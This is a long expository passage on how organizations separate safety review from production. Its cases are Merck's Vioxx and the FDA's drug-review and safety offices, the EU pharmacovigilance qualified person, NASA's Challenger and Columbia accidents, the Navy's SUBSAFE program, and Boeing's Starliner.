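The published paper reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In December 2005 Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal, published an "expression of concern" about the other three. They had learned of these in 2001, when the FDA released updated data, but had assumed that the authors heard of them too late to include them. Then a Merck memo from July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit and showed that at least two of the authors had known about them more than four months before publication.

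Merck replied that the three extra cases had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance and did not materially change the article's conclusions. Adding them raises the ratio only from 4.25 to 5.0. But Curfman told HealthDay, in *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, that they undid the paper's suggestion that only people already at high risk were in danger. He also said that a Merck editor had deleted data on heart attacks and deaths from a draft two days before submission. The editors later objected to the cut-off itself, because the trial kept counting stomach events for about a month after it stopped counting heart attacks. Whether or not anyone intended it, this difference favoured Vioxx on both measures.

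Merck had given the FDA all 20 cases before the article appeared, but the doctors who prescribed Vioxx were reading the smaller count in the article, and most of them would never look up an FDA review.

### The label and the withdrawal

The FDA and Merck agreed on a new label in April 2002, about 17 months after publication. The agency could threaten to withdraw a drug's approval, but it had no explicit power to order new wording, so it had to negotiate. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's safety office, criticized the result before the Senate. He said that the heart attack information did not go into the "Warnings" section, the high dose stayed on sale, and doctors kept prescribing it as often as before (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

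Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, provided the placebo comparison that VIGOR lacked. About 2,600 people took either a placebo or 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose. The Vioxx group had 46 serious clotting events and the placebo group had 26, with a rate nearly twice as high on Vioxx. Naproxen could not explain the difference because nobody in the trial had been assigned to take it. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning that the trial's safety monitors wanted it to stop.

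Merck's defenders credit it with withdrawing Vioxx without being asked by the FDA, and with having paid for the trial that showed the cardiovascular risk. Merck also stressed that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would explain why shorter trials had missed it. The journal that published the trial, APPROVe, later corrected that claim because the right statistical test did not support it. Critics mainly object to the delay. After VIGOR, Merck could have started a large placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks, but it got its answer four years later from APPROVe, a study of bowel growths. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault.

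Graham's own study implied that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he instead applied the risks seen in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to everyone who had taken the drug, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000.

### Two offices inside the FDA

The FDA had divided its work much as a company divides research from safety. Its Office of New Drugs reviewed applications and approved drugs, and a separate Office of Drug Safety studied what happened to patients afterwards. But the Office of New Drugs kept the authority to act on the safety office's findings, so the people who had judged a drug safe enough to sell also decided whether later evidence should change that judgment.

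GAO found that in 2005 the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office had also had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. Drug companies had been paying the FDA fees since 1992 to speed up approvals, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend any of these fees on monitoring drugs already on the market.

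The safety office mostly answered questions. In 2004 it wrote about 600 reports, called consults, and its staff initiated only 7% of them. Staff told GAO that some consults fell into a "black hole" because the Office of New Drugs replied late or never. The safety office couldn't tell GAO how many safety actions its staff had recommended that year because it kept no record of them.

Graham's account of Vioxx shows in the most detail how this worked for one drug. After VIGOR, he worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California, to measure the risk. The study took nearly three years. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, it covered the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its rival Celebrex. Graham found that the risk of heart attack and sudden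 death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on the lower dose.

In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference presentation of these results, which concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that managers threatened to keep him from presenting unless he changed the conclusion. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested by email that he revise it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor", and Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later.

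This is Graham's account of a dispute in which he was a party. The safety office was itself unsure about Vioxx in 2001, as its review of the side-effect reports shows, so the Office of New Drugs did not ignore a settled finding for four years. But Graham's point about structure does not depend on how the people involved treated each other. Sandra Kweder, the acting head of the Office of New Drugs, said at the same hearing that the idea of an independent safety office merited consideration, according to the Pink Sheet's *"Independent" Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*.

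GAO's other cases look similar, though the auditors chose only a few drugs and did not judge the science. In March 2004 safety staff recommended the FDA's strongest kind of warning for Bextra, another painkiller, after finding that it caused severe skin reactions 8 to 13 times as often as similar drugs. The reviewers in the Office of New Drugs disagreed and asked for another analysis, then accepted the recommendation about five months later. The safety staff also wanted Arava, an arthritis drug, off the market because of liver failure. When outside experts met in 2003 to advise the FDA on Arava, the reviewers presented their own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs.

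The reviewers' reason was that they believed some patients in the safety analysis did not have acute liver failure, or had it from another cause. They may have been right, and Arava stayed on the market. But the outside experts could have judged that for themselves if they had heard both sides. In 2004 the FDA also stopped an epidemiologist from presenting his analysis linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The heads of the Office of New Drugs and of the whole drug centre later told GAO that this had been a mistake.

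### What counts as proof

This was partly a disagreement between professions. Most reviewers in the Office of New Drugs were doctors who trusted randomized trials and thought data from ordinary medical care were "soft", according to *A Culture of Safety*, the Institute of Medicine's chapter on the drug centre. Epidemiologists in the safety office worked with such data every day. In Carlile's terms, the boundary was partly semantic, because the two sides interpreted the same study differently, and partly pragmatic, because accepting the study meant admitting that the approval needed revising.

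Graham argued that the reviewers wanted the same degree of certainty before and after approval. Demanding strong evidence that a drug works protects patients from useless drugs before approval, but demanding equally strong evidence of danger afterward protects the drug instead of patients. He compared this to refusing to call a gun loaded until 95 of its 100 chambers held a bullet. The comparison is statistically wrong, because passing a test at the 95% level does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drug is harmful. His underlying point is still good, because an agency that waits for proof of harm is deciding that patients should bear the risk in the meantime.

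The institute's committee seriously considered moving the safety function to a separate centre or agency but did not recommend it. Some people at the FDA thought the safety staff were too cautious because they saw a drug's injuries and never its benefits, and a separate centre would have made that worse. The committee proposed instead that a safety officer join the team reviewing each new drug, and that the safety and drug-review offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. The safety officer would then learn what the reviewers knew before approval and still have some power afterwards. The committee wrote that if these and the other reforms failed, the government might have no alternative to a larger restructuring.

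### The 2007 law and the agreement between the offices

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA much more power over companies. The agency could now order a company to study a suspected risk after approval, change a label or adopt a plan to control a drug's risks, and it could fine companies that refused. Before the act it mostly had to ask, and companies completed only about a quarter of the studies they had promised between 1991 and 2003. The act also let the FDA spend more of the industry's fees on safety monitoring. Funding for the safety office, by then renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, rose from about $31 million in 2006 to $71 million in 2008.

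The law did less about the balance between the two offices, which they addressed themselves in June 2008 in the FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*. The agreement gave their views "equal weight" on significant safety issues and made both offices equally responsible for resolving those issues. If the two directors disagreed, they had to take the dispute promptly to the head of the drug centre, with a written record of both positions. This was a real improvement on a consult that nobody answered. But the agreement was, by its own terms, purely procedural and not binding on the FDA, and the Office of New Drugs kept the authority to withdraw a drug's approval.

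GAO's auditors returned the next year and reported in *Drug Safety* (2009) that the safety office had gained authority only over the review of proposed brand names. That review helps pharmacists avoid confusing two drugs, but it does not address side effects such as heart attacks. The FDA also planned to give the office authority over two kinds of safety study but had set no date. Three quarters of the 52 employees the auditors asked said the safety office had gained influence. Of the 22 from the Office of New Drugs, 14 thought the two offices were now equal partners, but 17 of the 30 from the safety office said the Office of New Drugs still had more influence. Both groups are small, and GAO did not treat them as representative.

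Some things had improved in practice. Safety staff told GAO they now got answers to their consults, and the agency had 394 safety issues in a tracking system. The system still couldn't show how often the Office of New Drugs followed the safety office's recommendations. The FDA also had a formal procedure for staff who thought a decision endangered the public, but nobody had used it by July 2009. Thirteen of the 52 employees reported having a disagreement that serious. Several preferred to put their views in writing, and six had not heard of the procedure.

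The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that only seven of the 49 risk-control plans it reviewed had met all their goals. A GAO report released in 2016 found that the FDA's data on safety issues and required studies were incomplete and out of date.

### The European qualified person

The European Union makes one person inside each drug company responsible for safety monitoring. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every company that holds permission to sell a medicine must have, "permanently and continuously", a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, which means monitoring a medicine for harm once people are using it. European law has included this rule since the 1990s. The qualified person must live and work in the EU, or in one of the few neighbouring countries that follow its medicines law, and the company must give regulators their name and contact details. American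 law has no equivalent. Laws on AI have since adopted the idea of assigning responsibility inside a company.

The qualified person sets up and maintains the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of harm. A 2012 regulation requires the company to give this person enough authority to influence how the system performs. The European Medicines Agency's guidance adds that the qualified person should receive any information that bears on a medicine's risks, including results from ongoing trials and data held by business partners, and should be able to look up anything else that seems relevant. Regulators must be able to reach the person, or a deputy, at any hour.

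The company also keeps a master file describing the monitoring system, and must send regulators a copy within seven days if they ask. When an internal audit finds a serious fault, the company must note it in this file and can remove the note only after fixing the fault. An inspector who reads the file can therefore find serious faults that managers have left unfixed. At DuPont, by contrast, outsiders had no routine way of learning what the company's toxicologists had concluded.

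The directive does not, however, give the qualified person authority to halt a launch or withdraw a medicine. The legal duty to report dangers remains with the company, which also pays the person's salary. In some countries, national law can make the qualified person personally liable as well. That gives the person a reason to object, but it may also tempt the company to treat them as someone to blame. The rule mainly ensures that a named individual is supposed to know about each danger and that a regulator can contact that individual directly.

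### When a drug changes hands

Drug companies often sell medicines to one another or license partners to market them in other countries. A patient in Spain may then report an injury to a firm that did not develop the drug and has never seen its trial data. The firms handle this with safety data exchange agreements, also called pharmacovigilance agreements.

Under an agreement of this kind, one firm keeps the worldwide database of injuries and the other must forward new reports within a set number of days. European law requires companies to report serious suspected reactions within 15 days, so a partner that holds a report for two weeks leaves almost no time to assess it. The agreement also settles who writes the periodic safety reviews, who answers regulators and who searches the medical literature. A company may pay another firm to do this work, but it remains legally responsible.

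Under European guidance, a company that plans to buy a medicine should tell its qualified person as early as possible while it is investigating the purchase. The qualified person can then help decide what safety data to request from the seller, and can also ask for changes to the parts of the contract that deal with safety. This is unusual among the arrangements described so far because it gives a safety reviewer a formal role in the handoff. The buyer gets the case reports, but may still not learn why an assessor at the old company dismissed a cluster of them.

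### Evidence on whether the European rule works

The rule's effect is hard to measure because it applies to every company in the market, so there is no comparable group without it. Known failures show that the rule is not enough by itself. Vioxx was also sold in Europe, where Merck already needed a qualified person, and it stayed on sale there until the same day as in the United States.

In a worse case, the French company Servier sold Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed for weight loss, from 1976 until 2009. The rule was in force for more than the last decade of those sales. The drug damaged heart valves and probably killed hundreds of people. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at a hospital in Brest, did much to expose the danger by tracing cases among patients there. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter. A company willing to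 deceive its regulator can presumably also bypass its own qualified person.

Inspections provide better evidence for the rule. In 2012 British inspectors visited the Swiss company Roche and found about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that nobody had assessed for possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, many of which may have been caused by the patients' illnesses. Roche had a qualified person, but the reports had never reached the people who were supposed to assess them. The inspectors found the reports because European law gave them a system to check and a person responsible for it. The European Medicines Agency then had the reports assessed and concluded in 2013 that they did not change the balance of benefit and risk for any of the medicines involved.

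## NASA's space shuttle and the US Navy's submarines

NASA designed the space shuttle with its contractors, flew it and judged for itself whether it was safe. No outside regulator had to approve a shuttle flight the way the FDA had to approve Vioxx. Two of the five shuttles that went into space broke up in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven people died each time. Engineers had noticed the danger before each accident and had tried to get managers to act. The US Navy also certifies its own vessels. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy built a safety program that NASA later studied and partly copied.

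### Declaring the shuttle operational

Each space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol made them in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the whole shuttle program, and NASA headquarters in Washington gave final approval for launches. A concern about the boosters therefore had to pass from Thiokol to Marshall, then to Johnson, and then to headquarters.

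In 1982, after four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle operational. Largely the same people kept flying the same machine, so this was more a handoff between phases of work than between teams. But NASA had set up some of its safety arrangements for the development phase and let them shrink or lapse when that phase ended. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) described the result in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program".

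Marshall's safety office lost staff as the number of flights rose. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. A crew safety panel, which brought together engineers, managers and astronauts, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA meant it to last only through the test flights, and it disappeared in 1981 when its chairman retired.

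NASA also narrowed its reporting rules in March 1983. Until then, Marshall had to tell the program managers at Johnson about every problem with flight-critical hardware, including trends. Afterward, it had to report only problems with shared hardware or with the places where one part of the shuttle met another. Johnson's director of safety submitted the change and later said the old rules were not productive for the operational phase. Marshall kept writing monthly problem reports, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent none to the program managers at Johnson.

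The shuttle was too new for the lighter checks that are reasonable for a mature product. It had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and a new airliner makes far more test flights than that before it carries passengers. More flights also meant more surprises to track and less time to understand each one before the next launch.

Most of the remaining safety staff were embedded in the groups whose work they reviewed. Marshall's director of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where NASA launched the shuttle, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared it for flight.

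### How a burnt seal became acceptable

Workers assembled each booster from steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, had to keep burning gas from escaping. A layer of putty was meant to protect the rings from the heat, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either one.

The Rogers Commission traced the joint problem to a 1977 test, when the joint opened slightly under pressure although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He repeated the objection in two memos drafted for his branch chief in 1978 and 1979, and warned of "catastrophic failure" in the first. The commission found no reply to either memo.

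The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a burnt O-ring, and Marshall did not mention it at the headquarters review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so a failure of the first ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required most systems to survive one failure, so headquarters had to sign a waiver. It did so in March 1983, the same month that NASA reduced its reporting requirements. Many managers still believed the backup would work, and Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed it as a working backup five weeks after the accident.

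Erosion became more common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted the risk based on that margin of about 5%. After a flight in April 1985, a ring in a similar joint at the nozzle was missing 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and only the backup ring had held.

The engineers concluded that the leak test, in which workers blew air into the joint before launch, had missed a bad seal, so they raised the test pressure to the level already used on the joints between segments. But on those joints, the higher pressure had probably been making the erosion worse by blowing holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in a joint between segments, compared with more than half of flights after the test pressure on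 those joints went up.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the April flight by imposing a launch constraint, a formal finding that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. NASA's rules required him to tell the program managers at Johnson about the constraint, but neither they nor headquarters heard of it.

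Engineers also worried about cold. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature until then, and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments. Marshall's 18-page briefing on this said that low temperature had made leaks more likely. When the matter reached headquarters, it took up one page, which did not mention temperature. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back. In a real booster, the ring had well under a second to seal. In the tests, it stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

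Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice-president in July 1985 that the company risked losing a shuttle and its crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained that colleagues were too busy to help, and one of them began a memo with the word "HELP!" In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close old problems. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while still working on it. When asked why, one of its engineers told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but because of it nobody raised the constraint in the last review before Challenger flew.

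### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). According to the Rogers Commission, they telephoned Marshall at 5:45 p.m. to raise their concern. Marshall's deputy manager for the shuttle suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program at Johnson. The deputy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it.

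At 8:45 p.m. a larger group joined a second call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

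Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

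Around half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. Mulloy later testified that the matter had been settled at his level and that no launch rule had been broken. Aldrich said he had not known of Thiokol's objection, as did the launch director, the head of Kennedy Space Center and the headquarters official in charge of spaceflight.

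Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol could have stopped the launch, but it gave up that power after about two hours. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to please a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's comments had affected him much. Lund gave a different explanation, which could be true even if nobody put the contract first. Normally Marshall made Thiokol show that a booster was ready to fly. That night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the data weren't enough to prove it.

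Mulloy's doubts about the data had some basis, because a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the damaged flights, but they left out the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.3% chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003).

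Finding trends of this kind was part of the safety staff's job, but nobody had thought to invite any of them to the call. An invitation alone might not have changed the outcome, because reviewers also need to have done the analysis before the meeting. Marshall's head of quality admitted that his office already had the data on O-ring damage but had never assembled it properly.

### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

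The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff at the centers still got their funding from the programs they checked. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA never fixed it. In 2002 a task force proposed that a launch require three "keys", one held by an independent safety office and the others by NASA's managers and the contractor.

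Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2011) describes the foam as up to 27 inches long and 18 inches wide, moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster two flights earlier, in October 2002, and managers had decided that this was no reason to stop flying. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team looked up their reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

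The launch cameras did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing. The day after launch, the engineer in charge of studying the films asked for military pictures of Columbia in orbit. This was the first of three requests, and Spaceflight Now repeats the board's count of at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers who were by then trying to work out what the foam had done, asked for pictures through the engineering department instead of the mission's managers. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody and stopped the request. She had not asked the Debris Assessment Team. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote an angry email calling the refusal wrong but did not send it to Ham.

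Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also kept it from accepting an offer of images from the government's mapping agency, Furniss reported for FlightGlobal. The engineers had to show that the crew was in danger, but they lacked the pictures they needed to show it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof.

The engineers fell back on Crater, a computer model for estimating damage from debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. A Boeing team in California had always run Crater, but Boeing had just moved the work to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. The shuttle program had predicted in October 2002 that this move would increase the risk to flights. Columbia's was the first mission on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California,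 and nobody called the old team to ask whether the model applied. The California engineers had written down Crater's limits, but the Houston team lacked the experience to know how much those limits mattered.

The board traced the analysis as it moved up to management. The engineers' main slide mentioned the gap between the foam and the test data only at the bottom, under a title suggesting that the model was conservative. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the management team's meeting. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February as hot gas entered the hole in its wing. Gehman said nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew, but a later study for the board judged that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue them if it had learned of the damage early.

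This time safety staff were present with the Debris Assessment Team, in the engineering support room and on the management team, but the board found them "largely silent" in all three. It blamed this on their having neither funding nor expertise independent of the shuttle program. Separate funding would have solved only the first problem, because someone who relies on the program's engineers for every analysis has little to add when those engineers are unsure.

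### Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had spent years studying the Challenger records, expecting to find that they had knowingly broken those rules to keep to the schedule.

She called the first part of her explanation the "normalization of deviance". Engineers see something the design did not predict, such as a burnt ring. They study it, find a reason to think it tolerable and fly again. When nothing goes wrong, they come to expect burnt rings, and they judge the next, slightly worse result against that expectation instead of the original one. They don't experience this as breaking a rule. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, had compared the same reasoning to Russian roulette.

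Vaughan's second concept, "structural secrecy", describes how an organization's structure unintentionally hides information. Specialists see only their own part, rules determine which problems are reported upward, and each level shortens what it passes on. Examples include the 18 pages on cold weather that were reduced to one and the launch constraint that disappeared when a clerk marked the problem closed. Engineers had written most of this information down, so this differs from the loss of tacit knowledge that von Hippel's work would predict.

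If Vaughan is right, dismissing the managers does little good, since their replacements inherit the same precedents and reporting rules. The Columbia accident supports her view, because seventeen years after Challenger, different people had accepted foam strikes in much the same way. But this support isn't wholly independent, because Vaughan worked with the Columbia board and helped write its account of the similarities.

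Her concepts also explain some events better than others. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this history was enough to require a fix before the next launch. Normalization can explain the decision to keep flying, but secrecy can't. Neither concept fully explains the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers did not regard the cold as normal and Reinartz chose not to call Aldrich. The commission saw a habit at Marshall of keeping serious problems inside the center. Although this habit was organizational, each person who followed it could still have called someone outside the center.

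Normalization is also much easier to recognize afterward, because every engineering project accepts some unexpected results and most turn out to be harmless. A limit set in advance would have helped NASA, such as an amount of erosion that would stop flights until somebody outside the booster project agreed to resume them. NASA did have a figure of 0.090 inches, but when a ring lost nearly twice that, the person who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it.

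### SUBSAFE

USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. In this account, salt water then shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

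The Navy had been warned about Thresher's pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been bad, but Thresher went to sea with most of its joints untested.

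Within two months the Navy created the submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE does not try to ensure that a mission succeeds, so its staff never have to trade safety against mission success.

Three offices share the work at headquarters. The program manager builds or repairs the submarine and answers for its cost and schedule. The technical authority, an engineering office outside the project, controls the technical standards, and only it can approve an exception to them. A third office, for safety and quality assurance, runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who works under the program. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any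 of the three can halt the process until a problem is resolved. Mulloy, by contrast, was responsible for the boosters' schedule and also decided on his own whether to waive the constraint.

The Navy only partly separated safety review from its submarine programs. In 2003 the safety office and the technical authority's representative for submarines both belonged to the directorate for undersea warfare, whose head certified submarines after major repairs. The executive in charge of building new submarines also certified them. Requiring three offices to agree before anyone could sign gave more protection than the final signature did.

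They have to base their agreement on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. These are records such as weld forms, pressure-test results and material certificates, signed by the person who did the work and kept for the life of the submarine. The Navy can't certify a weld that has no record, however good the weld is, so a manager can't get a part certified by arguing that it's probably fine. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go to sea and, like Bell's audit rules, was set before any dispute began.

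Auditors check a sample of the records and installed equipment on each new or overhauled submarine. They also audit the working methods of shipyards, contractors, engineering offices and the headquarters that runs SUBSAFE. Whenever anyone opens a certified system for repair, the people who authorize, carry out and check the work must all sign for it. Certification therefore continues after the submarine enters service, whereas NASA relaxed its checks when the shuttle became operational.

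Each year the staff watch a video about the loss of Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. They also learn about Challenger. The training's effect is hard to measure, but a successful program produces no accidents to learn from, and without it new employees would know the rules only as paperwork.

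### The record and the forged tests

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, noted that the Navy lost no certified submarines in the program's first 50 years.

This is an impressive record, but the comparison overstates the program's effect. Most of the earlier losses were before 1945, in much more primitive vessels. Three came after the Second World War, but one was a battery fire and another a collision. Only Thresher clearly fits the kind of accident SUBSAFE exists to prevent. One such loss in about 18 years implies roughly three in the next 50, with about a 6% chance of none by luck, but a rate based on a single sinking is little more than a guess. Some direct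 evidence also supports the program. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which crushed its bow and killed one sailor, but it still surfaced.

The Navy's own reviews found that SUBSAFE had slipped in the 1980s. Sullivan told Congress that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Navy had made the safety office a separate organization in September 1985, four months before the Challenger accident, which added urgency to the reviews. Even with audits and evidence rules, SUBSAFE had begun to normalize deviance. Unlike NASA, it had auditors who noticed and managers who acted before the lapses caused an accident.

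A later case was harder for auditors to catch. Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings used in Navy submarines. According to the US Justice Department, she did this for more than 30 years and passed at least 240 batches of substandard steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy. A lab colleague discovered altered records in 2017. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

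No submarine is known to have failed because of the castings, though the Navy had to spend time and money checking them. Objective quality evidence depends heavily on the person who records it, because an auditor who compares a form with a standard will pass a good forgery. The foundry was also several handoffs away from the offices in Washington. Repeating a few of the tests on the metal would have been a better check than reading more forms.

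There are other reasons not to expect the same results elsewhere. The Navy has built similar submarines for decades and is their only customer. It can keep one in port until the paperwork is complete without losing sales to a competitor. Its staff work under military discipline, and many of its designers and senior managers join the submarines' sea trials. NASA shares some of these advantages, but a company selling a new kind of product has few of them, although it could still copy the separation of the three offices.

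### Technical authorities at NASA

The Columbia board took SUBSAFE as one of its models. It told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges*, Boehlert said the board had been able to draw on earlier inquiries that had recommended much the same thing.

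NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers under its chief engineer. In 2006 it changed to a broader arrangement, still in place, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding does not come from the projects they oversee. A project manager who wants an exception to a technical standard needs their approval, and a disagreement can go up both chains of command to NASA's administrator.

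Under the new arrangement, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded themselves as "no-go" at the final review for a shuttle launch in June 2006, because foam could still break off from part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and came back safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. He had heard the objection from the people who held it and took responsibility for overruling it, whereas the equivalent official in 1986 never learned that anyone had objected.

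### Starliner

Starliner was more complicated because NASA did not own the spacecraft. Boeing, which had changed its own engineers' reporting lines after the 737 MAX crashes, designed and operated the capsule, and NASA paid it to carry astronauts. NASA's technical authorities therefore had to judge Boeing's design, which they knew partly through the company's data.

Starliner's first crewed flight took off on 5 June 2024 for a stay of eight to 14 days, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). As the capsule approached the space station, several thrusters stopped working and the crew lost some ability to maneuver. They regained control before docking. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, but NASA and Boeing had since made changes and judged the capsule ready to carry people.

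In August 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should ride home in Boeing's Starliner capsule. Boeing believed it was safe. NASA's engineers could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave, and after polling its managers and technical authorities, the agency chose to bring Starliner back empty. NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason not to fly the crew, which it had not done with Challenger. The capsule landed without trouble in September, after 93 days, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

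NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, was much less favorable about how the mission had reached that point. NASA said the investigators found hardware failures, "qualification gaps, leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns". A qualification gap means that nobody had fully shown that a part would work in flight conditions. Technical authorities exist partly to catch such gaps before launch, so this finding counts against them, but the investigators blamed too many things at once to say how much of the failure was the authorities' fault. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed decision-making and leadership as well as technical flaws.

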